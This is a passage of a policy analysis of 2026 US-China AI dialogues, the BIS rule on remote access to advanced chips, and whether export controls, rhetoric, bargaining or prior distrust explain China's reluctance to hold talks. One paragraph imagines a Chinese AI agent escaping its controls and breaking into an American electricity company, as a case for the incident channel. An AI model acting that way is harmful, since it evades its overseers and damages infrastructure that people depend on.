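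China did retaliate against other American measures. In early August it tightened controls on drone-part exports to the United States, put six American entities on a countermeasures list and opened a security investigation into imported printing and copying equipment, among other steps. It was responding to measures by the US communications regulator and the Department of Homeland Security, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). MOFCOM threatened to go further if Washington added new restrictions. The AI talks began less than seven weeks later, so Beijing was able to retaliate over trade while preparing for them.

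### Talking about AI at a trade meeting

On 20 September Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and Greer, the US trade representative, in New York. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report published by China Daily, is mostly about trade and ends with one sentence saying they also held dialogues on AI. Four days later MOFCOM called this the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", as Global Times reported. It did not mention chips, give details of the AI discussion or say who took part.

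In New York, the two governments discussed AI within a series of talks in which they had already bargained over export controls, whereas before Geneva, Washington had refused to negotiate over its technology controls. The ministry that responds to those controls also announced the AI dialogue.

Governments can discuss two issues at one meeting without trading one for the other, so this was not necessarily linkage. Putting AI in the trade talks was also practical, because Bessent and He already met regularly and the two governments had no working AI channel.

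Officials very probably discussed export controls in New York, though perhaps not in the part of the meeting about AI. MOFCOM listed extending the trade truce among the meeting's subjects. The truce included Washington's suspension of the affiliates rule, which was due to end in November, and China's suspension of its own controls on rare earths. The two governments later extended the truce to 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Neither government's public statements suggest that it proposed a trade between AI safety and chips, though either could easily have done so.

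Holding the AI talks there therefore made it easier to link them to chip controls, but does not prove that anyone did. Better evidence would be China refusing to hold an AI meeting because of a chip rule, or offering to hold one in return for chips. The rule Washington issued in November gave Beijing a good reason to refuse.

### The channel for AI incidents

Xi visited Washington later that week. On 26 September both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House also said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

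The name is misleading because, under an executive order, the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI. The White House said Xi and Trump had agreed on the term, but two days later the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun still called the talks the "inter-governmental dialogue on AI".

Guo said that China was willing to continue the dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He linked the dialogue to a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and said that the United Nations should remain the main channel for global AI governance. He set no specific condition for Washington to meet. Washington could read "reciprocity" as a hint about chips, but Chinese diplomats use such words on almost every subject.

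Bessent said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. Suppose a Chinese company discovers that one of its AI agents has escaped its controls and is breaking into an American electricity company. Without a warning, American officials might conclude that the Chinese military was attacking. A quick message could prevent that if they believed it.

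EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the two governments had not publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. These details matter because a channel is useless if nobody answers. After the United States shot down the Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China had declined a call between the two defence ministers.

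The channel would also require very little of China, since a government can promise to report accidents without slowing its AI development or giving up any chips. China's agreement is therefore good evidence that it was willing to talk, but almost no evidence of whether it would accept limits.

### The November rule on rented computing power

Chinese companies could not import the best American chips, but they could rent them in other countries. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Morales (2026) reported in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, gained access to the chips at a data centre in Norway through a subsidiary in Singapore.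 The B200 is much more powerful than the H200, the best chip that Washington had agreed to sell to China.

On 16 November 2026 BIS announced a rule against this. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the 132-page document was an "interim final rule", so BIS could put it into force before the public had commented. It took effect on 19 November.

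The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates remote access to advanced chips mainly by controlling their supply to data centres. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company based in China. The same applies to companies based in Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes, and to foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places. If a data centre starts serving such a customer after receiving its chips, its owner or operator may also need a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule does not ban rentals outright.

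"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,840, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 is about 758. A data centre can therefore give a Chinese company the use of about 750 H100s before it passes the threshold. The limit in chips depends on the model:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | about 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | about 15,840 | about 760 |
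| B200 | about 36,000 | about 330 |

By this measure, ByteDance's 2,000 chips in Norway come to about 72 million TPP, six times the threshold.

The total covers only the computing power that a data centre makes available to companies from the restricted countries. A site with 50,000 H100s could rent 500 to a Chinese company and the rest to Europeans without passing the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies either to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share work and copy data as if they were a single facility. An operator could not avoid the rule by putting 500 H100s for the same customer in each of two linked buildings.

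It is less clear whether several Chinese customers would be counted separately or together. BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" based in a restricted country, while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 500 H100s at one site, the operator might be well below the threshold if they are counted separately, or well above it if they are counted together. The law firm advised companies to consider commenting on how BIS calculates the total.

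TPP measures speed rather than total computation, so on its face the threshold limits how many chips a customer can use at once but not how long it can use them. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in about two months in late 2024, using 2,048 H800s, which do the main calculations as fast as H100s. With 758 chips, it would have needed about five months. A Chinese company could therefore still train a respectable model below the threshold, but by 2026 the leading developers were using far more computing power. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's estimates had about 2,000 times as much computing power as the rule allows without a licence.

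BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the video or product to show someone next. This could matter a great deal to ByteDance, which could keep renting chips to run TikTok's recommendations but would need a licence to rent as many for training large language models. Both uses can run on the same kind of chip, so the data centre would have to find out what its customer was using the chips for.

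The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks smugglers are especially likely to divert them to China. American-owned companies in these countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. In the same rule, BIS formally repealed Biden's diffusion rule and its controls on model weights, removing one of the measures that had connected export controls most directly with AI safety.

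BIS said it wanted to make it harder for companies from the restricted countries to train advanced models with American chips. It cited the dangers of weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation, but, as in 2022, it restricted civilian companies as well as military ones.

### Why Washington acted that week

The rule came out the day Trump left for Asia, where he was to meet Xi. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Bessent also led the American side in the AI dialogue. Any separation in Washington between AI talks and chip controls was now largely gone.

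Bessent could have offered to delay the rule in return for a concession at the summit, so publishing it beforehand was a strange bargaining tactic unless he meant to offer exemptions or delays later. American politics is a simpler explanation for the timing. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted that the new rule could help the department answer such criticism.

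Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed the Megaspeed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If so, at least one senior American official expected chip controls to cause diplomatic trouble. Trump did not say whether the concern included the AI talks, and it may have been only about trade.

### China's threat

Two Chinese ministries responded on 17 November. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to what the two sides had agreed (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the two leaders' consensus and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. It also asked Washington to go back to resolving differences through consultation (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote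 access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

MOFCOM's threat left Beijing wide discretion over how to respond. BIS had already issued the rule, so Washington would seem to be persisting unless it withdrew or softened the rule, but MOFCOM set no deadline. Neither ministry threatened to suspend the AI dialogue or made its next meeting depend on the rule. This would have been an obvious time for China to link the two issues openly if it had wanted to.

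China does not seem to have carried out the threat by early December 2026. It retaliated within a day in December 2024, but after the first chip rule in October 2022 it took two months to file a trade complaint and more than seven to restrict purchases from Micron.

### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. According to Ng, Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. In his opening remarks, Xi spoke of managing differences and building on recent progress. Trump called him a friend and said they would never have a problem while they were both in charge.

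Trump sounded more reluctant than Xi on AI. He warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). They had differed in much the same way at the White House in September. Xi's position was easier to take because he spoke in general terms, and a call for human control does not commit China to delaying any particular model.

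BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo mostly collects news from other outlets. The phrase could mean anything from a ban on certain uses to a promise to keep talking. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest, though without defining it.

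Bessent described a more specific agreement the day after the meeting. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would cover far more than the 2024 Lima agreement, which applied only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent's wording is looser, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. His remark in a television interview is also weaker evidence than the matching statements both governments published after Lima.

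### Whether the November dialogue took place

The White House had promised that the Super Intelligence Dialogue would meet by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides would share methods for testing models and set up the alert channel at an upcoming dialogue in Shenzhen. A week later, EconoTimes reported that the talks were still expected that month.

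By early December neither government seems to have announced that a separate session had taken place. Bessent may have discussed AI with Chinese officials while he was in Shenzhen, the two presidents' conversation may have replaced the planned session, or the session may have been postponed. Both governments published accounts of the Geneva meeting soon after it ended, and Chinese state media reported the New York dialogue the next day. The lack of similar reports this time suggests, but doesn't prove, that no formal meeting of experts took place.

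If China did postpone the session because of the chip rule, that would be the best piece of evidence since 2022 that export controls explain its reluctance. But officials were also preparing a summit, and the Americans were dealing with the Nvidia scandal, either of which could also explain any delay. Neither government has publicly blamed the other for a missed meeting.

### What can be concluded from November

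Xi's conduct counts against the simplest version of the controls explanation, that new controls reliably make China unwilling to talk. Washington imposed a new chip control three days before he was due to meet Trump. Xi could have cancelled the meeting or left AI off the agenda, but he met Trump, discussed AI and asked for more cooperation on safety. The bargaining explanation, which predicts that China would attend and press harder on chips, is harder to judge because nobody has published a full account of what Xi said in private.

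Xi also had strong reasons to be friendly that were unrelated to AI. He was hosting the summit, and a public quarrel with Trump would have spoiled it. Both men had spent a year maintaining a trade truce, and they expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. Xi may have been as angry about the rule as MOFCOM was but thought a stable relationship was worth more than a protest.

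The rule had also done little harm by then. Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Beijing may have wanted to see how many licences BIS would grant before deciding how to respond. Beijing had also spent much of the year urging Chinese companies to rely less on Nvidia, so it may have minded the rule less than ByteDance did.

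November is therefore a better test of whether Xi would let a new control disrupt a summit than of whether the control would make his officials less cooperative afterwards. Those officials will face a harder choice in early 2027, when the truce expires on 10 January and the deadline for existing data centres falls five weeks later.

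## How far words and controls can be told apart

China has closed other official channels with the United States since 2022, and its reasons for doing so are clearer than the reasons for the gap in AI talks. If Beijing often suspended talks over trade restrictions, or over what Americans wrote, the same cause would more plausibly explain its reluctance to discuss AI.

### Why Beijing closed other channels

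Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in early August 2022. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists eight steps that Beijing took in response on 5 August. It cancelled calls between regional military commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended climate talks and joint work on drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal immigrants. The visit gave Taiwan no weapons and did not reduce China's trade. Beijing objected to its symbolism, so this case offers the most support for the explanation that threat rhetoric made China reluctant to discuss AI risk. A government that gives up useful talks over a symbolic act might also give them up over hostile language, although a visit by such a senior politician is very different from an essay by a private citizen.

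The channels reopened even though Washington could not undo the visit. The two countries' climate envoys had kept talking informally, without agendas, notes or decisions, according to Climate Home News' *Biden and Xi unshackle Cop27 climate teams to formalise talks*. Biden and Xi let them resume formal talks when they met in Bali that November. The White House announced the return of the military channels a year later, after the Woodside summit of November 2023, along with renewed cooperation against drugs and the agreement to hold talks on AI.

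Meetings between the defence ministers involved a separate dispute over sanctions. Washington sanctioned Li Shangfu in 2018 for buying Russian weapons, and Beijing made him defence minister in March 2023. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that China repeatedly ruled out meetings while the sanctions remained, although American officials said the sanctions did not prevent one. China was less direct in public. When a reporter asked about Li on 22 May, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the United States should lift its sanctions immediately, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on May 22, 2023* (2023). Eight days later, two reporters asked whether the sanctions were why China had refused a meeting in Singapore. She told both that Washington knew the reason, and did not mention sanctions, according to the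 ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on May 30, 2023* (2023).

There were other possible reasons, such as the strain that Pelosi's visit and the shooting down of the Chinese balloon had put on relations, which Bertrand and Hansler mention in *China rejects US proposal for defense chiefs to meet in Singapore*. The episode shows that China can insist on a condition without stating it at a press conference. Its public silence about chips when it agreed to AI talks in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that China had set no condition.

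Washington never lifted the sanctions on Li. Beijing removed him as defence minister in October 2023. After the Woodside summit, an American official told reporters that the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, could meet his counterpart once China named one, according to PBS. Dong Jun took the post in December. He and Austin spoke by video in April 2024, according to DW's *US, China defense leaders hold first talks in 18 months* (2024). They met in Singapore on 31 May for about 75 minutes, according to Michigan Public (2024).

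China gave its clearest public reason for closing a dialogue in July 2024, when it put nuclear arms control talks on hold. Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian blamed American arms sales to Taiwan (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four packages, together worth just over $1 billion, that Washington had approved since the last nuclear meeting in November 2023. They included military electronics, spare parts for fighter aircraft, drones, and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving at a target.

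At the same press conference, a reporter asked Lin about new chip restrictions that Washington was considering. Lin accused the United States of "malicious attempts to block and suppress" China's chip industry, but he did not say that any talks would suffer, even though he gave arms sales to Taiwan as the reason for closing a channel. This suggests that Beijing cared more about Taiwan than about chips when deciding whether to hold talks, but the evidence is imperfect because Washington had not yet adopted the restrictions and there was no scheduled AI meeting for China to cancel.

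The nuclear channel stayed closed for more than two years. In February 2026 a Chinese ambassador said it was not "fair, reasonable or realistic" to expect China to join three-way talks with Russia, according to Arab News' *US meeting Russia, China teams in Geneva on nuclear issue*. But American officials held quiet talks with China that year about its growing arsenal and an alleged nuclear test, Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports. In October the Chinese embassy in Washington was still saying that the United States had to create the right conditions for arms control talks by respecting China's key interests, according to Russian state media outlet Sputnik's *中国驻美使馆：对与美讨论军控持开放态度，但需美方创造条件* (2026). On 19 November Xi, Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set out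 no steps towards limiting their arsenals, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

By then Washington had partly removed the cause of China's complaint. Congress had informally cleared about $14 billion of arms for Taiwan in January 2026, but the White House had not taken the next step, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan*. Trump called these sales a "very good negotiating chip". But he had approved about $11 billion of arms for Taiwan in December 2025, so China agreed to the dialogue even though the sales had not ended.

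| Channel | Stated or reported trigger | Type | What reopened it | Last major chip rule before reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Symbolic act | Presidents' meeting in Bali, November 2022 | October 2022 rule, five weeks earlier |
| Military talks | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Symbolic act | Presidents' meeting at Woodside, November 2023 | October 2023 revision, four weeks earlier |
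| Defence ministers' meetings | US sanctions on Li | Sanction | China replaced Li; the ministers spoke in April 2024 | October 2023 revision, six months earlier |
| Nuclear arms control talks | Arms sales to Taiwan | Arms sale | Presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, November 2026 | Rule on rented computing power, three days earlier |

The triggers for these closures all concerned Taiwan or the treatment of a senior Chinese official. China did not attribute any of the closures to something an American had written or to an export control. This counts against both words and controls as explanations, at least for why Beijing would refuse to meet at all.

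More surprisingly, the last column shows that Beijing restored climate, military and nuclear talks within six weeks of a major new chip rule. The timing is partly coincidental, since the presidents often meet at summits in November and BIS had issued its rules shortly before them. Even so, a new chip rule did not stop Beijing from reopening a channel when it had other reasons to.

### China's older distrust of arms control

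Chinese distrust of American arms control proposals is older than the chip controls. Hiim and Trøan (2021), in *Hardening Chinese Realpolitik in the 21st Century*, studied how Beijing's thinking about arms control had changed. Summarising a decade of Chinese assessments in War on the Rocks, they wrote that Chinese strategists generally see arms control as power politics and that many do not take American calls for it at face value. Most of that decade came before Washington banned companies from supplying ZTE in 2018, so chip restrictions cannot have started this distrust.

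China's distrust of arms control was plain in official policy by 2020, when the first Trump administration was pressing it to join nuclear talks with Russia. The Japan Times (2020) quoted Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy, as saying that China considered the American effort insincere and hostile. According to the article, Beijing also suspected that strong countries use arms control to undermine the security of weak ones. A Chinese official who held this view of nuclear arms control could suspect a proposal to limit AI even without chip export controls.

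Chinese scholars have described a distinct national approach to arms control. *Keeping Pace with the Times*, an article in the journal *International Security*, contrasts this approach with the classical theory, which grew out of American and Soviet experience. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* draws on work by the Chinese arms control expert Wu Riqiang to explain Beijing's position. China supports several multilateral treaties but insists that nuclear issues be tied to its wider relations with the other country.

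Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, found a similar attitude among Chinese officials, who wanted the two countries to stabilise their political relationship before dealing with nuclear weapons. Officials who think this way would probably raise chips at a meeting on AI safety even if they didn't expect to get any chips and didn't much resent the controls. They would find it strange to discuss a dangerous technology with Washington while ignoring Washington's main policy towards it.

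The distrust has changed over time, however. China published white papers on arms control in 1995, 2005 and 2025. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the latest repeatedly blames "a certain country", meaning the United States, much more directly than the earlier ones did. An analysis published by UTS (2025), an Australian university, argues that Beijing is now mainly interested in making nuclear deterrence between itself and Washington more equal, and less interested in arms control or disarmament. Relations deteriorated over the twenty years between the last two papers, a period that includes all of the chip controls and race rhetoric. The distrust may therefore predate the controls and rhetoric but have grown because of American policy, which makes it hard to treat as a separate cause.

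Some of what looks like distrust may be self-interest. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* attributes China's limited interest in bilateral nuclear agreements to its smaller arsenal, which gives it reason to keep its warhead numbers and launcher locations secret. A country with few weapons can lose a lot by telling a rival where they are, even if it trusts that rival to keep its promises. China may be reluctant to disclose how many AI chips it has or how well its best models perform for the same reason. If so, its reluctance should diminish as it catches up, whereas deep distrust would probably last longer.

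### Why the causes are hard to separate

Alarm in Washington about China's progress produced both threatening language and chip controls. In statistics, this alarm is called a confounder because it influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. Chinese reluctance could rise with the number of American essays about an AI race even if nobody in Beijing read them, because the same alarm was producing chip rules. It could also rise with the chip rules even if Chinese officials were reacting to what Americans said instead.

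The language also helped bring about the controls, partly through researchers who argued for them and later joined the government. Whether Beijing would have been less reluctant if Washington had issued the same rules in milder language is a separate question from whether Washington would have issued the rules at all without the threat narratives, though people often treat the two as one. If the answer to both is no, the narratives share responsibility for the reluctance even though Chinese officials were reacting only to the rules.

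A chip rule also signals American intentions. An earthquake in Taiwan could deprive Chinese companies of as many chips as a BIS rule, but it would not make Beijing suspicious of an invitation to discuss AI safety. Mao Ning made a similar point at her press conference on 22 May 2023, when she asked whether American requests to talk were sincere while Washington was imposing sanctions on Chinese officials, institutions and companies. She was objecting to what the sanctions revealed rather than to how much harm they did. If chip controls discourage talks in the same way, they do so partly by communicating hostility, and much of the effect people attribute to controls is close to what the words explanation describes.

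Strict controls and hostile language have mostly gone together since October 2022, which makes their effects hard to separate. Washington eased some controls in 2025 while keeping its race rhetoric, but it tightened others and held no AI talks with China that year. November 2026 came closer to combining strict controls with friendly language, because Trump called Xi a friend in the same week that BIS restricted rented computing power. Xi kept talking about AI, which suggests that a president's friendliness may matter more than a new rule, but he had other reasons to avoid a quarrel that week.

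The general state of relations is another confounder, because the two governments tend to restore channels in groups. At Woodside, they agreed to discuss AI and also restored military talks and cooperation against drugs. The Geneva meeting took place four weeks after the defence ministers' first call. When the presidents agreed to restart AI talks in May 2026, Trump said he had also discussed reducing nuclear weapons and had received "a very positive response", according to Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. AI talks may have depended mainly on whether Xi wanted a calmer relationship with Washington, for reasons that included Taiwan and tariffs.

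Xiao does not try to separate the causes either. She thinks the main obstacles to work on AI misuse are political rather than technical, and that progress needs a minimum of mutual confidence. In her view, new restrictions, rivalry narratives, and researchers' fear that attending meetings could make later travel harder all reduce that confidence. Someone who takes part in these debates in Beijing may experience them all as part of the same hostility.

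There are also too few cases to compare. American and Chinese officials have announced only two government meetings on AI, in Geneva and New York. Counting controls instead gives slightly more evidence. Washington issued large sets of chip controls in October 2022, October 2023, December 2024 and November 2026, and China announced no suspension of government talks in response. If each set had an even chance of causing a suspension, the chance of four in a row without one would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. If the chance each time was one in five, the result would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. It is therefore unlikely that controls usually close channels, but they may sometimes do so. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because Beijing had already closed many channels over Pelosi's visit by October 2022 and had fewer left to suspend.

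The wording of Chinese complaints does not help much in telling the two explanations apart. The foreign ministry uses stock phrases for many purposes. Mao Ning used the phrase "correct perception" in May 2023 while answering a question about sanctions, so Wang Yi's later request to Sullivan for a "correct perception" of China is weak evidence for the words explanation. A complaint about chips is also ambiguous, because an official could make it out of anger at losing them or in the hope of getting them back.

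### Process tracing

When there are too few cases for statistics, political scientists often use process tracing. They set out the steps by which a cause would have led to an outcome, work out what evidence each step should have left, and look for that evidence.

Some traces are more informative than others. The American political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished several kinds of test in the 1990s. An explanation must pass a "hoop test" to remain plausible, but passing it does not prove much. For example, a murder suspect must have been in town that night to be guilty, but so were thousands of other people. "Smoking gun" evidence strongly supports an explanation, but its absence does little to rule the explanation out.

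The suspension of nuclear talks in July 2024 is a useful test case. Arms sales could have caused it only if Washington had approved some before China decided to stop the talks. Washington had, so the explanation passes a hoop test. Lin's statement is close to a smoking gun, because he expressly gave the arms sales as the reason for the decision. But American officials had already been complaining for weeks that China would not schedule another meeting, and Lin gave his reason when a reporter asked about those complaints. China may have lost interest in the talks earlier and then used the arms sales to justify a decision it had made for other reasons. Lin's statement does not rule this out, even though it is far clearer than anything China has said about why AI talks lapsed.

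For the AI talks, the controls explanation requires a longer chain of events: BIS issues a rule, Chinese ministries assess the damage, someone senior concludes that American safety proposals have the same purpose as the rule, and the officials preparing for an AI meeting receive stricter instructions. Outsiders can see the rule and some of what the delegation does, but not the decisions in between. A dated instruction telling delegates to avoid technical discussion because of a chip rule would be conclusive evidence of the link.

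If American rhetoric made Beijing reluctant, a Chinese official or adviser must have read it before Beijing decided how to approach the talks. The best-known essays on the AI race cannot explain Beijing's approach to the Geneva talks in May 2024, because they came out later. Earlier speeches and reports could have influenced it, but nobody has shown that any of them changed a decision about AI talks.

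If the bargaining explanation is right, Chinese negotiators should have named the chips or tools they wanted and what they would give in return. Singer's remark about a rejected trade in 2024 is only a hint of such an offer. If prior distrust explains China's reluctance, China should have been cautious with other governments too, including those that had done less to restrict its chip supply. It sent a similar delegation to its AI talks with Britain in 2025, but this is weak evidence of such caution because a government can staff its delegations the same way out of habit.

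### A worked example with invented numbers

The best-known fact about the Geneva meeting is that the Chinese delegation raised American technology restrictions. People who attribute China's reluctance to the controls cite this as proof of resentment, while McGuire cites it as proof that China wanted technology. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can show how much the fact supports each interpretation. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

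Each of the four explanations starts with a 25 percent chance of being correct. Each also gets a probability that the Chinese delegation would have raised chips in Geneva if that explanation were true. A delegation angry about the controls would almost certainly have mentioned them, so the controls explanation gets 0.9. Bargainers would have been just as likely to mention what they wanted, so the bargaining explanation also gets 0.9. Officials who mainly minded American rhetoric might have complained about that instead, so the words explanation gets 0.4. Officials with a general distrust of arms control might have objected only to limits, but they also tend to connect one dispute with another, so the prior distrust explanation gets 0.6.

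Multiply each starting probability by the corresponding figure, then divide the result by the total of all four:

| Explanation | Starting chance | Chance of raising chips | Product | Revised chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | about 32% |
| Words | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.100 | about 14% |
| Bargaining | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | about 32% |
| Prior distrust | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.150 | about 21% |
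| Total | 1.00 | | 0.700 | |

The revised figures add up to 99 percent because of rounding. With these inputs, the Chinese protest makes the words explanation less likely and the controls and bargaining explanations more likely. The last two started out equally likely and remain so, because a protest about chips is equally probable under both. The protest therefore cannot show whether China was expressing a grievance or making an opening bid, though people usually cite it for that purpose.

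The drop in the chance of the words explanation depends heavily on the figure of 0.4, which may be too low, since officials offended by American rhetoric might still have preferred to complain about rules that Washington could withdraw. If the figure is 0.8 instead, the total becomes 0.8 and the revised chances are about 28 percent for controls, 25 percent for words (the same as its starting chance), 28 percent for bargaining and 19 percent for prior distrust. Controls and bargaining are equally likely whatever figure is used for words.

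To keep the arithmetic simple, the calculation also assumes that exactly one explanation is true. A more realistic version would allow for combinations and need many more invented numbers.

### Evidence that would distinguish the explanations

Telling grievance over chip controls from bargaining requires evidence that is much more probable under one explanation than the other. If the two start out equally likely, a document that is three times as probable under bargaining makes bargaining three times as likely as grievance. Another protest about chips would not change the odds, because it is equally probable under both.

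Internal Chinese documents would be the best evidence. The Geneva delegation's instructions might show whether it protested to put a grievance on the record or to open negotiations over particular products. Reports by research institutes might show whether American essays reached senior officials and whether anyone acted on them. But Chinese law generally opens state archives only after 25 years, which would be 2049 for Geneva, and lets the authorities keep sensitive files closed longer.

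People who took part could speak sooner. Chinese delegates could describe their instructions, and Americans could say whether China offered anything in return for chips. But even a truthful Chinese delegate to Geneva might not know why he received his instructions, because the experts who talk to foreigners do not always know why their leaders decide things. In lecture slides on China's nuclear build-up, Zhao (2024) noted that Chinese experts had been unaware of it and did not understand the reasons for it. Leveringhaus (2025) argues that nuclear experts in China are losing influence.

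Researchers could also learn a lot if Washington changed its controls without changing its rhetoric. The H20 ban of April 2025 came close, because the public learned of it from a company filing rather than an official's speech. But the two countries were in the middle of a tariff war and had no AI talks under way, so researchers had no good way to see how the ban affected China's willingness to talk.

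The November 2026 rule may be a better test, because BIS does not normally publish its licence decisions. If BIS quietly refused most applications while American officials kept speaking about China as before, Chinese companies would notice and probably tell their government. One would then expect Chinese officials to become less cooperative about AI risk if controls explain their reluctance, but not if words do. If they were bargaining, they would keep attending talks and ask for the licences.
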